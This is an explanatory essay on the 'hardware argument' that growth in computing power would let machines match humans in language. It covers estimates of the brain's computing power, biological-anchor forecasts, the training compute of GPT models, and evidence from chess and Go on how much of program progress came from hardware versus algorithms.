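# Does Moore's law justify expecting machines to match humans in language?

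## What is the argument from Moore's law to human-level language?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or microscopic switches, on a computer chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for any steady growth in the computing power that a dollar buys. Since the 1970s, some researchers and writers have made what can be called the hardware argument, that this growth gives good reason to expect machines to match humans even in abilities as complex as language. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) made an early case for it in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. Its most famous example came in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, after forty years in which faster hardware had helped chess programs improve from atrocious play. On this view, further hardware improvements would lead machines to master conversation,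 translation and writing too.

Samuel Albanie, a computer-vision researcher, restated the argument in December 2025 as the "Compute Theory of Everything", in an essay that New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes at length. He was persuaded in early 2021, when a simple system that used far more computing power outperformed the specialised designs he had spent months on.

### What doubles, and what doubling does

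Gordon Moore (1965) wrote about manufacturing cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected the doubling to last at least ten more years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. Intel's *Moore's Law* gives the count for a new memory chip of that year as 65,536. In 1975 Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, which credits the engineer Carver Mead with the name "Moore's law". Moore himself had not called it a law, and Intel, which he co-founded, describes it as an operating principle and a commitment, not a force of nature.

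Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand. Twenty multiply it by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. A thousandfold increase takes about twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years, and about ten if it doubles every year.

A transistor count does not directly measure computing power, which is the number of basic operations a machine can perform per second or, for a whole job, in total. Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Researchers today mostly count FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and write the rate per second as FLOP/s. The two units do not convert exactly, because an instruction need not be an arithmetic operation. Price-performance is the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. It matters most to the hardware argument because a fast machine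 cannot advance research if no researcher can afford it.

### Moravec's rising flood

Moravec (1998) gave the argument its fullest form in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, two decades after his first paper. He wrote that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. His first evidence came from thirty years of computer vision. A program with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could follow a patch of grey, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Reading machines had a similar history. At around 10 MIPS, good programs recognised printed letters using hand-built detectors for parts of each letter. Past 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Extra power therefore made learning practical as well as speeding up old methods, and learning replaced work that programmers had been doing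 badly.

Moravec argued that artificial intelligence had stalled after 1960 because its programs did not get the extra power that computers were gaining. This was his answer to the obvious objection in 1998, that computers had improved enormously and AI had not. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as hardware became cheaper. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), the summary of a book chapter, traces the change from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power per program began to double yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and even translate. Chess was the great exception to the stall. Its programs had kept improving because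 computer makers lent them their best machines for the publicity. On this account, AI's slow progress supports the hardware argument, because the field had never had the hardware it needed.

Moravec then compared human skills to a "landscape of human competence" in which height represents how hard a skill is for a machine. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computer power is like water rising over this land. In 1998 it was reaching the foothills, having flooded the lowlands fifty years earlier and eliminated the jobs of human calculators and record clerks. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century, and machines would be able to talk with any human on any subject as intelligently as a human would.

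Language has no label in the picture, but that last step plainly includes it. Twenty years earlier, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) had listed language with seeing, hearing and common sense among the things computers did worst. He ordered the heights this way because large parts of the nervous system serve these old, natural skills, so they feel effortless to us but take a machine a lot of computation, while the reverse is true of arithmetic.

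### Kurzweil's longer trend and Drum's short version

The argument requires computers to keep improving until they match humans, but many engineers in the 1990s expected chips to stop improving within a decade or so. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that the improvement did not depend on silicon chips. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found growth long before chips existed. It ran through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology improved slowly, then fast, then levelled off, and the next one took over. Moore's law describes the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

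Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the general claim behind the chart. It holds that the rate of progress grows because people use the products of one stage of technology to build the next. In his simple model of this, V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, then W grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too. This is consistent with Kurzweil's data, in which the doubling time was three years before 1950 and had fallen to about one year by 2001. The model deserves less weight than the chart because Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W and did not measure it.

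Kurzweil also explained why such growth surprises people. In an old story, a man asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway across the board he has about four billion grains, one large field's worth, and by the end he has bankrupted the emperor. Kurzweil reckoned that computers had completed slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War and were just entering the second half of the board.

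Kevin Drum, a blogger, gave the popular version of the argument in Mother Jones' *our coming robot revolution* (2011). He was responding to a magazine article about the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that try to pass for human in a five-minute conversation. He thought human-level AI needed hardware about a million times more powerful, which is twenty doublings, plus another few decades of software development. Two years later, in a passage quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013), he explained AI's poor record so far by saying that computers had climbed from a trillionth of a brain's power to a billionth, a millionth and a thousandth, and that even a thousandth of a brain is "a bit of a joke".

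### The argument in five premises

None of these writers set the argument out as a formal proof. Put together, their case for language comes to this:

1. The brain does a finite amount of computing, and a machine that does as much, with the right program, can do what the brain does.
2. Machines will pass that amount, at a price researchers can pay.
3. Success in games tracked computing power.
4. Language differs from games in amount, not in kind: it needs more computing of the sort that games needed.
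5. Methods and data will follow once the hardware exists.

In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained that his own, similar argument uses the brain's processing power to estimate what hardware a copy of human thought would need, not to define or measure thought. Premise 1 likewise doesn't equate speed with intelligence, though it is easy to read that way. The argument could hold even if Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS were badly wrong. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, ten more doublings would cover the difference, a delay of ten or twenty years.

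Premises 3 and 4 are both built into the flood metaphor. Water has one level, so a single quantity determines which skills go under, and no skill can stay dry merely because nobody has found the right method. Moravec defended the metaphor on the grounds that computers are universal, because a general-purpose machine with enough speed and memory can run any program. That rules out a skill that no program could reach, but it leaves open how hard the program is to find.

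The economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged this argument in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Moravec's success stories were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought progress there was limited by processor speed, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, Moravec had drawn his evidence from the cases most favourable to him, and there was no particular reason for progress in other fields to keep pace with hardware. Language could easily be one of those other fields. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". This reply concedes a good deal to Hanson, because faster hardware does not supply that knowledge.

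The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5, for which its defenders offered several mechanisms. Moravec argued from evolution. Octopuses, birds, whales and apes evolved intelligence largely independently, which suggests that it is not a fluke, and natural selection produced it in a limited number of trials, at most about 10^18 by his count. Kurzweil proposed to scan the brain and copy its design. In Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), Drum wrote that software was "almost certainly the gating item", but that once brain-scale computers became cheap, tens of thousands of researchers could experiment on them instead of the one or two hundred with gigantic budgets. Cheap hardware would then bring the software sooner, though no one knows how much sooner.

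### Three conclusions, and three roles for hardware

People draw at least three different conclusions from these premises, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One claim is that human-level language is possible for a machine in principle. Premise 1 is enough to support this, and the claim would remain true even if chips never improved again. Another claim is that machines will eventually match humans. This also needs premises 2 and 5, but they don't have to say when the progress will happen, since a fifty-year delay in hardware or software would not make the claim false.

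The boldest conclusion is that hardware trends can be used to predict when machines will match humans in language. This requires all five premises to hold, along with numbers for the size of the target, the speed of growth and the lag between having the hardware and having the program. Going from 100 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes twenty doublings, which means twenty years at one doubling a year and forty at one every two years. The lag is harder to estimate because it can't be read from a hardware trend. Moravec expected cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s but did not expect machines to match the last human abilities until around 2050. Drum, in 2018, expected affordable hardware in about a decade and true AI in two or three decades. In both forecasts, the earlier date comes from the hardware trend and the later one depends on the author's judgement.

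More powerful hardware might be necessary for human-level language, sufficient for it, or might only affect how soon it arrives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, touched on all three possibilities in a page of *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that more power was sufficient, because the ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the processing power. He also doubted that it was necessary, since he thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

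To show that hardware is necessary, one must establish a minimum amount of computing that language requires, and a single fluent program on an old computer would refute it. Moravec, in *ripples and puddles* (2000), called the idea that existing hardware was enough "preposterous" for sight and hearing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Written text arrives at only a few dozen bytes a second, so any minimum for language has to come from how much processing the brain does on the words. To show that hardware is sufficient, one needs a machine that reaches the human level through added computing power alone. Kurzweil called brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

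Moravec's claim in his exchange with Hanson was that "under current circumstances" computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". Supporting it requires historical evidence that abilities advance when hardware does and stall when hardware stalls. That evidence must also separate the effect of hardware from the effects of the money, people and data that tend to grow alongside it. Hanson asked whether, on this theory, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary machines would reach human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have enough computing by year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson answered that the model was incomplete until someone could say how the rate of successful trials depends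 on machines and researchers together. Without that, hardware trends can predict when machines will reach human-level language only if the people working on it keep up.

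## How much computing power would human-level language take?

We can't use a hardware trend to predict when machines will match humans in language unless we know how much computing power that takes. Moravec and Kurzweil had no fluent machine to measure when they made their forecasts, so they estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do everything a human brain does.

### Moravec's calculation from the retina

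Moravec began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

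- 100 instructions × 1 million detections = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, to match the brain

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that each cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec could have scaled by the number of neurons, or nerve cells, instead. He estimated that the retina has 100 million and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would have cut his answer to 1 million MIPS. Volume may be the better guide if the connections between neurons do most of the computing, since connections take up room, but the comparison with the retina can't show whether they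 do.

Moravec's figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He envisioned very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He estimated that Deep Blue's special-purpose chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov were near equals, so the two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which Moravec thought plausible.

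But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the retina calculation had come out ten times higher, Kasparov would have needed an efficiency of 1/300, which sounds no less plausible. Such efficiencies vary widely even in Moravec's own estimates. He rated human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 10^14 of what he thought the brain could do. Because the efficiency could take such a wide range of values, the chess result is compatible with almost any large estimate of the brain's computing power. At most it suggests a minimum of 3 million MIPS, and only if Kasparov's brain had to do as much computation per game as Deep Blue did.

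Moravec also checked his estimate using memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte per MIPS, so this again gives 100 million MIPS. But Moravec attributed that ratio to computer buyers, who keep choosing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory, and it is hard to see why neurons should follow it.

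### Why the estimates differ so much

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, which gave roughly 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure of 10^14. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so counting every signal includes many duplicates. Moravec's method avoids this because it estimates the computing power a program would need to do the same job as the tissue. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina more redundant than the rest of the brain, so he treated 10^14 and 10^17 as lower and upper bounds.

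He said the lower estimate, 10^14, holds only if programmers know how to replace a group of a thousand neurons with something simpler. If they can't learn how to do that without first building a whole brain, the saving will come too late to help anyone reach human-level AI. The hardware requirement therefore depends partly on how well people understand what the brain is doing.

Kurzweil's figure in 2001 was 2 × 10^16, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the general ability of a human mind.) In a 1988 book, Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13, a tenth of his later estimate.

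The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods:

- Estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Bostrom's count of signals is a simple version.
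- Take a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate and scale up, as Moravec did.
- Work out a ceiling from the brain's energy supply, using Landauer's principle, a physical limit on how little energy it takes to erase a bit of information.
- Use the rate at which parts of the brain communicate as evidence of how much they can compute. Carlsmith discussed this only briefly.

He put most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms, which gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He trusted estimates based on the retina less, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and newer models of its neurons suggest higher numbers. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that a machine would need more than 10^21.

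These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith pointed out that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that nothing less would do, and that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble how the brain does it.

The experts disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Some start with a simple model of the neuron that has had some success and want evidence that more detail matters, while others start with all the chemistry and want evidence that any of it can be left out. Experiments can't yet show which side is right. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. We know far less about the circuits that handle language.

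The range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans just over thirteen doublings, so the forecast date is uncertain by thirteen to twenty-seven years, depending on the doubling time.

### Running a mind and training one

These figures all estimate the operations per second needed to run a finished mind, and they exclude the computation needed to produce one. In machine learning, producing a system means training it by running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting it each time. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that labels pictures. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

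Moravec knew that training a program and running it take different amounts of computing power. He noted in 1998 that text and speech programs took months or years to train, after which every customer's copy was "born" fully educated, and he imagined factory supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots they trained. But he based his forecast of when humanlike robots would arrive on the price of the machine that would run the mind.

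By Carlsmith's figures, hardware with enough computing power to run a mind was already on sale in 2020. A chip costing about $10,000 could do roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17. Yet no machine in 2020 could do everything a human mind can, so unless the estimates are far too low, computing power alone isn't enough to produce a mind.

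Including training raises the estimate of the computing power required, but training also supports the weakest premise of the hardware argument, that methods will follow once the hardware exists. Training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Researchers with enough computing power can therefore produce part of the missing software, provided that the training method works and there is enough data.

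### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, which is a much broader target than language. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra treated computing power as the key bottleneck and drew her guesses, which she called anchors, from biology.

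One anchor is a human lifetime, on the assumption that training a machine might take about as much computing as a brain does while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra doubted that this would be enough, since the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She raised the estimate to a median of about 10^28 operations and still gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

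Another estimate comes from evolution. A newborn brain is already the product of natural selection, so a machine that starts from nothing might have to repeat that work too. Cotra multiplied the time since the first animals with neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the combined computing rate of all the nervous systems on Earth at any moment, about 10^25 FLOP/s, to get 10^41 FLOP. This leaves out the computing needed to simulate the world those animals lived in, but Cotra still regarded it as an upper bound because engineers, unlike natural selection, can aim at a goal.

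She put most weight on estimates between these extremes. For these she assumed a neural network (the kind of program behind today's language models) that needs about as much computing to run as a brain does, and asked how many examples it would take to train one that large. The amount of computing needed for training depends on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. That amount is fairly small if feedback takes a second, but enormously larger if it takes months or years, as it might for running a company. *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), reports that her combined forecast gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2052.

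### Does biology fix what a machine needs?

Yudkowsky argued that even careful estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI can't predict when it will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either a brain or a future AI would use it.

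In his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Only the first has a charted trend, and the computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, so the hardware trend has no fixed target.

He was confident that a skilled builder could manage with less computing power than the brain uses. Neurons are slow, typically firing at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do a vast number of things at once. One fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their parallel steps in turn, but the reverse doesn't generally hold when each step depends on the one before. He also asked why the supercomputers of the time didn't at least match a spider's agility and vision if comparable hardware was nearly enough.

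In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky answered that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of her estimate. He argued that Cotra described one expensive route to transformative AI, and that by the time it is affordable, someone will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one, so her figure works as a soft upper limit. Karnofsky made the same point in another essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he also agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method.

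Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. The estimate is an upper limit only if the compute-heavy method would eventually work, and he suspected that a GPT-type language model enlarged to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Later evidence has favored Karnofsky on this point. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that progress had mostly followed the measured trends and that no new approach had replaced the old one.

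Yet he also found that dropping all but the most plausible of Cotra's anchors barely changes her forecast. Her big mistake was to assume that methods would improve much more slowly than they did. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that biology was the wrong basis for forecasting a date, although Yudkowsky expected the improvement to come from a different kind of AI.

If Karnofsky's soft limit holds, it supports the claim that machines will eventually match humans. Yudkowsky objects to predicting the year, which depends on methods nobody has invented yet.

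### What language models actually use

Fluent machines now exist, so we can compare the computing power they took with the estimates. The figures below for GPT-2 and GPT-4 are Epoch AI's, as quoted by MacAskill and Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The GPT-3 figure comes from Alexander.

| Training or its biological counterpart | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.9 × 10^21 |
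| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 |
| A human brain from birth to age 32, at 10^15 FLOP/s | about 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor | about 10^28 |
| All nervous systems over the course of evolution | about 10^41 |

GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, but GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science, law and history. GPT-4's training took about twenty times the lifetime figure and a minute fraction of the evolutionary one, so fluency did not require computation on the scale of evolution. If Carlsmith's full range for the brain replaces the single value of 10^15, the lifetime figure ranges from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and both GPT-3 and GPT-4 fall inside it. This supports the view that language was within reach of affordable hardware. It doesn't refute Cotra, who was estimating the computing power needed for a far more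 capable system.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run three years after GPT-4 would use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This figure is an extrapolation, and most of the data on the largest recent runs are informal estimates.

GPT-4 can't do everything a 32-year-old can, so the ratio of twenty doesn't measure how much less efficiently machines learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse's much larger ratio, about 100,000, isn't a measurement either, because it assumes that a hypothetical future model trained with 10^29 FLOP would equal a human being.

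A standard language model does roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per parameter (the adjustable numbers set in training) for each token it produces. OpenAI's largest GPT-3.5 model of late 2022 had 175 billion parameters, so it needed about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk, that is 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain and a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's 10^15. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't do this calculation for them. Newer models may also write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, which multiplies the computation needed for a reply.

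The computing power required has also fallen, as Yudkowsky expected. Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, beat that GPT-3.5 model by 73.0 to 64.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while using about a twentieth of the operations per token. The price of a million tokens at that standard fell from $20 to about $0.04 in under three years. One test is a narrow measure of language, but such a large drop in the cost of the same score is hard to reconcile with the idea that a given level of ability requires a fixed amount of computing power.

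None of this proves that a machine can match the brain with less computing than the brain uses, because a language model doesn't have to balance a body or process a constant stream of images. A fair comparison would count only the computing the brain uses for language. That share is hard to isolate, because someone explaining how to fix a bicycle draws on years of seeing and handling bicycles. If it were a tenth, every estimate above would fall by a factor of ten, which is small next to the factor of 10,000 between the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range.

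## What did chess and Go show about computing power?

One premise of the hardware argument is that success in games tracked computing power. Chess is the best place to check this, because programmers have worked on it since the 1950s and the Elo rating is an agreed measure of how well a program plays. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three-quarters of the points in their games. A keen tournament player might be rated 1,500. Kasparov was rated about 2,850 when he lost to Deep Blue.

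Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, charted the best chess programs' rise from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He credited a handful of good ideas, a store of openings and endings, well-adjusted scores for positions, and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. That emphasis is hard to justify from the chart alone, because the ideas and the hardware improved over the same forty years.

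### How a chess program looks ahead

A chess program chooses a move by listing every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on. Programmers call the result a game tree, because the possibilities branch at every turn, and call a single move by one player a ply. In principle, a program could follow every branch to the end of the game and work backwards to find the best move. In chess that tree would contain about 10^60 positions, so real programs stop after a certain number of plies and score each position they reach. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as one point and a knight or bishop as three, then adds points for well-placed pieces. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

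Each extra ply multiplies the work. If a player has 10 moves at every turn, looking four plies ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means scoring a million. Real chess positions offer about 38 moves, so a 12-ply search would have to cover about 10^19 positions. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning, in which they stop examining a move once it is clear that another is better. Pruning cuts the effective number of moves per turn to roughly its square root, so a 12-ply search takes only about 4 billion positions. The work still grows exponentially, by a factor of about six (the square root of 38) for each extra ply.

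In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, recounts that early programmers, many of them from psychology, did not want to search this way. They tried to make programs consider only the moves a thoughtful human would. No program of this kind got past the level of an ordinary tournament player. In the late 1970s, David Slate and Larry Atkins of Northwestern University let their program, Chess 4.x, examine every legal move instead, an approach known as brute force. They thought it played at a level between 1,400 and 1,600 rating points. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated between 1,800 and 2,000, because the faster machine could look a little further ahead. Later measurements showed that each extra ply was worth 200 to 300 rating points.

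According to Hsu, faster hardware made chess programs measurably better once programmers had switched to brute force. So even in chess, the game that best fits the hardware argument, the gains from computing power depended on a method that could use it, and programmers took about thirty years to settle on one.

Deep Blue used the same method with far more hardware. Its 480 custom-made chess processors could each search up to 2.5 million positions a second, but coordinating them wasted most of that capacity and left a total of about 200 million positions a second. This was enough to look 12 plies ahead along every line of play, and 40 or more along selected lines. Hsu thought that Deep Blue probably judged any single position no better than a middling amateur would, and that it beat Kasparov by judging so many. But he said in IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming* that a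 closer look reveals "a lot of selective elements" in addition to brute force, and he found that better scoring and better selection also raised the program's rating.

### The price of a rating point

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. For the years up to 2006, they used games between programs and humans. By then programs had become too strong for human opponents, so for later years they used the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. They measured computing power by the positions a program examined per second. They then plotted ratings against computing power on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, and fitted a straight line to the 31 data points.

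The line rises by 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and it accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. IBM's engineers had used a similar figure, 200 points, when planning Deep Blue's hardware. For Go, the researchers had 104 data points from 1990 onwards. The slope was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

The chess slope can be used to check how much of the yearly progress hardware would predict. Chess programs used on average 38% more computing power each year:

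- 1.38 is 10^0.14, so a year's growth is 0.14 of the way to a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale
- 0.14 × 242 points = about 34 points a year

Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so the growth in computing power predicts about nine-tenths of the gain. Moravec's figures lead to a similar result. A ten-millionfold increase in computing power is seven tenfold increases, which at 242 points each comes to about 1,700 of the 1,900 points that programs gained between 1956 and 1997.

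The slope also shows that steady gains in rating require exponential growth in computing power. Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, so climbing from 1,500 to 2,500 takes about 14,000 times as much computing power, and climbing another 1,000 points takes 14,000 times as much again. This is because of how the game tree grows. Searching one ply deeper requires a sixfold increase in speed and adds about 200 points.

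Moore's law suited chess well for this reason. Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, close to the 38% annual growth in the computing power chess programs used, and this steady doubling produced a steady rise in ratings. Ratings kept rising past the human level, and by 2021 Stockfish was rated 3,547, 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. But as Thompson and colleagues point out, if computing power stops getting cheaper, the cost of each further gain grows as fast as the computing power it needs.

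They found the same pattern in weather forecasting. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit for each tenfold increase in computing power, and computing power accounted for 94% of the variation. This is some support for extending the lesson of chess to other problems. But weather forecasters already had equations for how the atmosphere behaves, and needed computers fast enough to solve them in finer detail. We can't use the results for chess and weather to work out how much a tenfold increase in computing power would help with a problem where nobody has the equations.

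### Did the hardware cause the gains?

Two things that both rise steadily will lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other, even if neither affects the other. Between 1957 and 2019 computers got faster and programmers got better ideas, so the 88% can't be read as the share of progress that hardware caused.

Thompson and colleagues tested for this by comparing changes in ratings with changes in computing power, instead of comparing their levels. In Go the relationship mostly held, at 209 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. In chess it fell to 93 points and accounted for only 3% of the variation. They consider this a harsh test because programmers may need time to make full use of a faster machine. They base their causal claim mainly on experiments that engineers in these fields had already run.

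*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), by Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a 1970s experiment in which copies of the chess program Belle played each other, differing only in how far they searched. Each extra ply of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Better programming ideas cannot explain the gain because the program stayed the same. More computing power caused better play, though with smaller returns as the play improved.

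Grace also estimated how much progress came from better algorithms in six areas of computing, including game playing, physics simulation and the factoring of large numbers. In the tasks she studied, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total. Chess programs had improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and her noisy estimates were consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of that. Better algorithms mattered too, since a later version of the program Rybka was about 200 points stronger on equal hardware than the version that had been the world's best in 2006.

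These shares are rough. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, note that for chess and Go, Grace estimated how much improvement Moore's law would have delivered and attributed the rest to software, so any error in the hardware estimate becomes an error in the software one. Grace also warned that people tend to measure and report the problems that are improving fastest. Her figures may therefore overstate the contribution of ideas in computing as a whole, but this is less of a concern for chess, which people chose as a test long before they knew how it would turn out.

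A more direct way to separate hardware from ideas is to run a new program on an old computer. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, came close to this by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could search. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level with about 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486, an ordinary PC processor that went on sale in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. Moravec had put Deep Blue at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, roughly 40,000 times as much.

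That ratio is only approximate, because it depends on Moravec's rough conversion. Hippke also did not use a real 486, and he gave the program more memory than such a machine might have had. By comparing Stockfish with the leading programs of earlier years, he estimates that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. McCarthy's suspicion that good programming could make up for slow hardware seems to have been right about world-champion chess, since a desktop computer available three years before a supercomputer reached that level would have been enough.

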